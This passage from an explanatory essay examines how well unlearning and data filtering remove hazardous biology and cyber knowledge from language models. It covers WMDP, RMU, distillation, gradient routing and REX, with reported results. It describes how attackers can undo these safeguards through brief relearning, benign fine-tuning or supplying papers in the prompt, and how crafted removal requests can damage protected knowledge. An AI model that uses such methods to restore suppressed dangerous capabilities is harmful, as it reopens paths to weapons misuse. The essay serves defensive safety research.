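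This weakens exact unlearning too, because a model retrained without the forget set may still answer the dangerous question. The forget set is also hard to define. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, point out that researchers who want to remove a capability usually choose texts that illustrate it, and these texts need not come from the training data. When they don't, "retrained without the forget set" no longer describes a particular model.

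Differential privacy doesn't carry over to dangerous knowledge, for two reasons. It limits how much one sequence can raise the chance of a right answer, which gives little protection if that chance is already high. At ε = 2 (with δ = 0), one document can make wrong answers at most 7.4 times rarer, so a model that would be right half the time without that document could be right up to 93% of the time with it. More importantly, DP-SGD is designed to preserve what many documents have in common. For knowledge spread over 24,453 documents, group privacy at ε = 2 gives a combined ε of at least 48,906, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Deduplication can reduce the number of copies of a key, but it can't merge thousands of papers that discuss the same subject in different words.

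A minimum number of queries is no easier to establish, because a useful explanation can take countless forms. For the same reason, a filter that compares outputs with a list of forbidden strings can miss such explanations.

### The WMDP benchmark and its proxies

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests. Many studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its four-option multiple-choice questions include 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Publishing questions about real weapons could spread dangerous information, so experts wrote questions about related but fairly harmless topics. The benchmark therefore measures *proxy knowledge*, which tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

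A model can score well above chance on the biology questions without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, about two thirds of the original set. They also built a version with 1,076 questions in which the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

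Even with better questions, it is unclear how proxy knowledge relates to actual danger. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that helping with a biological weapon may require other abilities, such as using software tools or interpreting images. A model could fail the test and still help an attacker in ways the questions don't cover, or pass it and lack the practical skills an attacker needs. Testing for a key avoids this problem because the tester looks for the same string an attacker would use.

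### RMU and how easily it comes undone

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method, RMU, which is one of the three methods that Deeb and Roger later tested. RMU works on a model's internal state, the list of numbers h that a layer computes for each token. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, and then trains the model to minimize

loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α · average of ‖h − h_original‖² on ordinary text

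When the text concerns the hazardous topic, the first term pushes the state toward a meaningless point, at a distance set by c, leaving later layers without usable input. The second term keeps the state close to its original value on other text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A model can meet this objective by no longer using the facts, even if it still stores them.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested how easily such edits come undone. They applied several methods to Llama 3.1 8B, and then trained each edited model for five passes on 50 documents from the forget set. That is only about 60 updates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for RMU, for a variant called Adaptive-RMU, and for gradient ascent:

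| | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8 | 44.2 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 25.9 | 64.7 |
| RMU, after relearning | 69.4 | 44.1 | 64.6 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 | 25.6 | 61.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU, after relearning | 68.7 | 44.2 | 64.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 26.6 | 26.8 |
| Gradient ascent, after relearning | 24.7 | 26.6 | 28.7 |

After training on fifty documents, the RMU model regained 27.4 percentage points and the Adaptive-RMU model 30.2, averaged over the two hazardous subjects. Both returned almost to their original scores. Most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the weights after unlearning, because fifty documents are unlikely to have taught the models the answers to more than 3,000 questions. The same training raised the biology score by at most 0.7 points in three models that unlearning had barely changed,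 so the documents seem to have added little new knowledge.

Gradient ascent resisted relearning only because it had damaged the model so badly that the model's general knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing. A developer who reported only the two WMDP columns could present gradient ascent as the most durable removal of the three.

Tests on held-out questions support the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues used RMU to remove biology facts from a model, then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 49.8%. In the equivalent cybersecurity test, however, their most robust method limited accuracy after retraining to 31.6%.

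An attacker may not need hazardous text to restore the removed knowledge. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, fine-tuned edited models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, after removing the life-science portions. RMU had lowered one Qwen3.5 model's score on the biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%, and after this fine-tuning the score rose to 78.3%. A company that adapts such a model for customer service could restore the hazardous knowledge without intending to.

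### Damage to neighboring knowledge

Removing a key should not take anything useful from a model, but removing dangerous knowledge can also remove useful knowledge related to it. Ataee and Triantafillou also asked models 100 ordinary questions about computer security, covering the kind of material a defender needs. Models that unlearning had left almost unchanged answered between 79 and 82 correctly. Models answered 58 correctly after RMU and 32 after Adaptive-RMU, which is close to guessing.

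The damage can also reach subjects with no obvious connection to the removed one. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, show that a model's internal representations of unrelated people, brands or groups may overlap, so that removing one makes the model less accurate about another. They warn that someone could request permitted removals in order to damage knowledge that the developer wants to protect. The usual checks would miss this damage because they only cover what the request named.

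### Leaving the topic out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data instead of editing a finished model. Their full procedure sends any document with enough terms from a keyword list to a small language model, which checks whether the document concerns the hazardous topic. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the second check and removed every document the keyword list flagged. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models, which scored at chance on the harder version of the biology test, where they never see the answer options together.

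They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered topic, over about 10,000 updates. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods for editing a finished model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the comparison methods, but it didn't revive the knowledge in the filtered models, presumably because there was little to revive.

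Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract before each question. The filtered models answered well, using facts from the abstracts that they had not learned in training. A method called *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal state, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

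This failure has no real counterpart for keys, because anyone who can put a key in the prompt already has it and gains nothing from the model. A model that can explain a technical paper, however, may greatly help someone who has the paper. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the gain is limited when the information is easy to find, because a person could also search for it directly. That is less reassuring when the person could find the paper but not understand it.

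They also tried teaching the model falsehoods by having another model rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect facts and adding the results to the training data. They expected this to lower scores further, but it often raised them. One explanation they suggest is that the rewritten documents made the model more familiar with biology vocabulary, which helped it exploit hints in the questions. If so, the test was partly measuring the model's ability to use hints rather than its knowledge.

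Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can produce an insult without precise information, whereas a technical fact comes from a few documents. By that reasoning, keys should be the easiest case for filtering.

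### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained on the hazardous text can try *distillation*, which means training a new model, the student, to match the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues asked whether a student would acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer appears in its outputs.

They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model represented perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs on both Korean and English text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model learned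 Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

Two models can therefore behave almost identically on the tested text while one retains far more of the removed material. This is direct evidence that a guarantee about outputs doesn't protect against someone who has the weights.

The English-only model wouldn't exist in practice, so they next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Distilling these into fresh students also made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as after training on perfectly filtered data. To save computing power, they then replaced the random starting weights with a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

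starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise

At α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy, and at α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. More damage made the removal more durable but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

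The results on WMDP were weaker. Distillation made the removal more durable in Gemma 2 2B, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by an average of 4.88 points. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off between durability and MMLU score. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they trained the student model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining did.

Distillation might also work for keys, provided the developer leaves the key out of the text the student trains on. But it wouldn't come with a proof, because the student learns from the outputs of a teacher whose weights depend on the key, so the student isn't independent of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested distillation on languages, arithmetic and WMDP, but not on random strings such as keys.

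### Confining a topic to removable weights

Filtering misses some hazardous documents and flags some harmless ones. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. The paper introduces a method that tolerates such mistakes better. It builds on *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 to control which weights learn from which data.

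The developer reserves a small share of the weights for the hazardous topic and sorts the training data into three groups. Text that clearly concerns the topic may change only the reserved weights. While the model trains on text that clearly doesn't, the program sets the reserved weights to zero so that the model learns to work without them. Text that might concern the topic trains the whole model in the usual way. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

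The method tolerates missed documents because once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, an unlabeled document on the topic mostly changes those weights too. To measure this, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After removal, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models.

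They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one trained without any removal:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
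| Reserved weights | 92 million |

The reserved-weights method held up as long as the strictest filter, and the model retained more knowledge of neighboring subjects. But the model needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The models were also tiny, too small for WMDP to be informative, so the researchers judged biology knowledge by how well a model predicts text. They expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when the information is in the prompt.

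A developer can use the same idea to give different users access to different knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model in which every layer has a small extra module for each sensitive topic. The label on a training document determines which module learns from it, and the developer can later switch each module on or off. One such model nearly matched five models trained on separately filtered data.

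Both methods have to begin with pretraining. Jin and colleagues developed a method for models that are already trained, specifically *mixture-of-experts* models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A component called a router picks a few experts for each token. Qwen3.5, one of the models they tested, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time.

The method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. These start as copies of the experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and the model processes general text without them. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text to the original ones. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

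On Qwen3.5, this lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. It also lowered the MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2, with much of that loss in biology and health. Putting the new experts back raised the biology score to 80.8%, which is good evidence that they held most of the lost biology knowledge.

REX also held up better in the test with 250 million tokens of general instructions, in which plain RMU had rebounded to 78.3%:

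| Model | Biology score with REX, before → after fine-tuning | With RMU, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

The two columns are not quite comparable. Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before fine-tuning the REX models and removed them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb whatever the training revived. Someone who downloads the public version can't do this because they don't have those experts. The comparison shows that a developer can continue training safely, but it doesn't show how well the published model would resist fine-tuning by others.

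The developer also keeps the experts so that approved researchers can use the complete model. But a small file now contains the hazardous knowledge in concentrated form, and the developer has to guard it as carefully as a key.

### Does removal have to be complete?

These results can be read as a sign that removing dangerous knowledge is hopeless. A random key is short, isolated and easy to test for, yet no certificate covers its removal from an ordinary finished model. Dangerous knowledge has none of these properties. The relearning results for RMU support this reading, as does the ease with which filtered models use information in a prompt.

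The argument is sound as a claim about proof. No method described here guarantees that a model lacks a body of knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues note that their attacks can give only a lower bound on how bad things are. But the argument goes too far, because a key is not the easier case in every respect. Removing a key is hard partly because the removal has to be almost perfect, since a program can quickly guess a few missing tokens.

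Gaps in technical knowledge are harder to fill by trial and error than gaps in a key. If a project takes 20 steps and a model has a 95% chance of giving correct advice on each, the chance that all 20 answers are right is 36%, assuming errors are independent. At 80% per step, it is about 1%. In practice, errors aren't independent, and a person may already know some of the steps or look them up. But someone who follows bad advice in a laboratory loses time and materials, and may not learn which step was wrong. Partial removal can therefore reduce the danger, even though it would be nearly worthless for a key.

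A more hopeful view is that safety requires making attacks harder, not proving that the knowledge is absent. O'Brien and colleagues defend their results this way. They concede that 10,000 updates is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could run many more. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good training text. The WMDP questions and documents, which are harmless proxies, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and text about actual weapons should be harder to assemble.

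That argument is plausible but largely untested, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort spent on such a dataset and its effect on a model is poorly understood. The effort required may also protect less than it seems to, because once one group has restored the knowledge in a public model, it can publish the restored weights for everyone else to use. A developer who keeps the weights private avoids this problem and can also monitor prompts, so partial removal is more useful there. All the filtered models here are also small. A more capable model can presumably infer more from the text that remains, which would weaken filtering where it matters most.

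The hopeful reading is still the better guide for developers, because they can only choose how hard to make it for an attacker to recover the knowledge. But that reading doesn't justify telling the public that the knowledge is gone.

### Which lessons transfer?

The best-supported lesson for both problems is to keep the data out of training from the start, but doing so removes more useful text when the target is dangerous knowledge. A program can replace a key with a placeholder and keep the rest of the file, while a topic filter usually has to drop whole documents, including any legitimate science they contain.

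Testing by relearning also carries over to dangerous knowledge, but it requires a control model that never learned the topic, because one fact about a virus may imply another, which is never true of random keys. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could serve as controls, and they are public, along with a matching unfiltered model.

A record of what went into training supports the proof of independence for a key. It can't do that for dangerous knowledge, but it is still useful because it lets a developer find and remove the relevant documents before the next training run. By then, experts may have changed their minds about what counts as dangerous.

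The precise tests for keys don't carry over to dangerous knowledge, because nobody can rank a body of knowledge among thousands of random alternatives or search a dataset for its hash. There is also no issuer who can cancel it.

Conversely, a method that removes knowledge well enough may fail to remove keys. In the Spanish experiment, less than 1% of the unlabeled text's effect leaked into the rest of the model. That is an excellent result for a language, but the figure is an average over millions of tokens, and what leaked could include a complete key.
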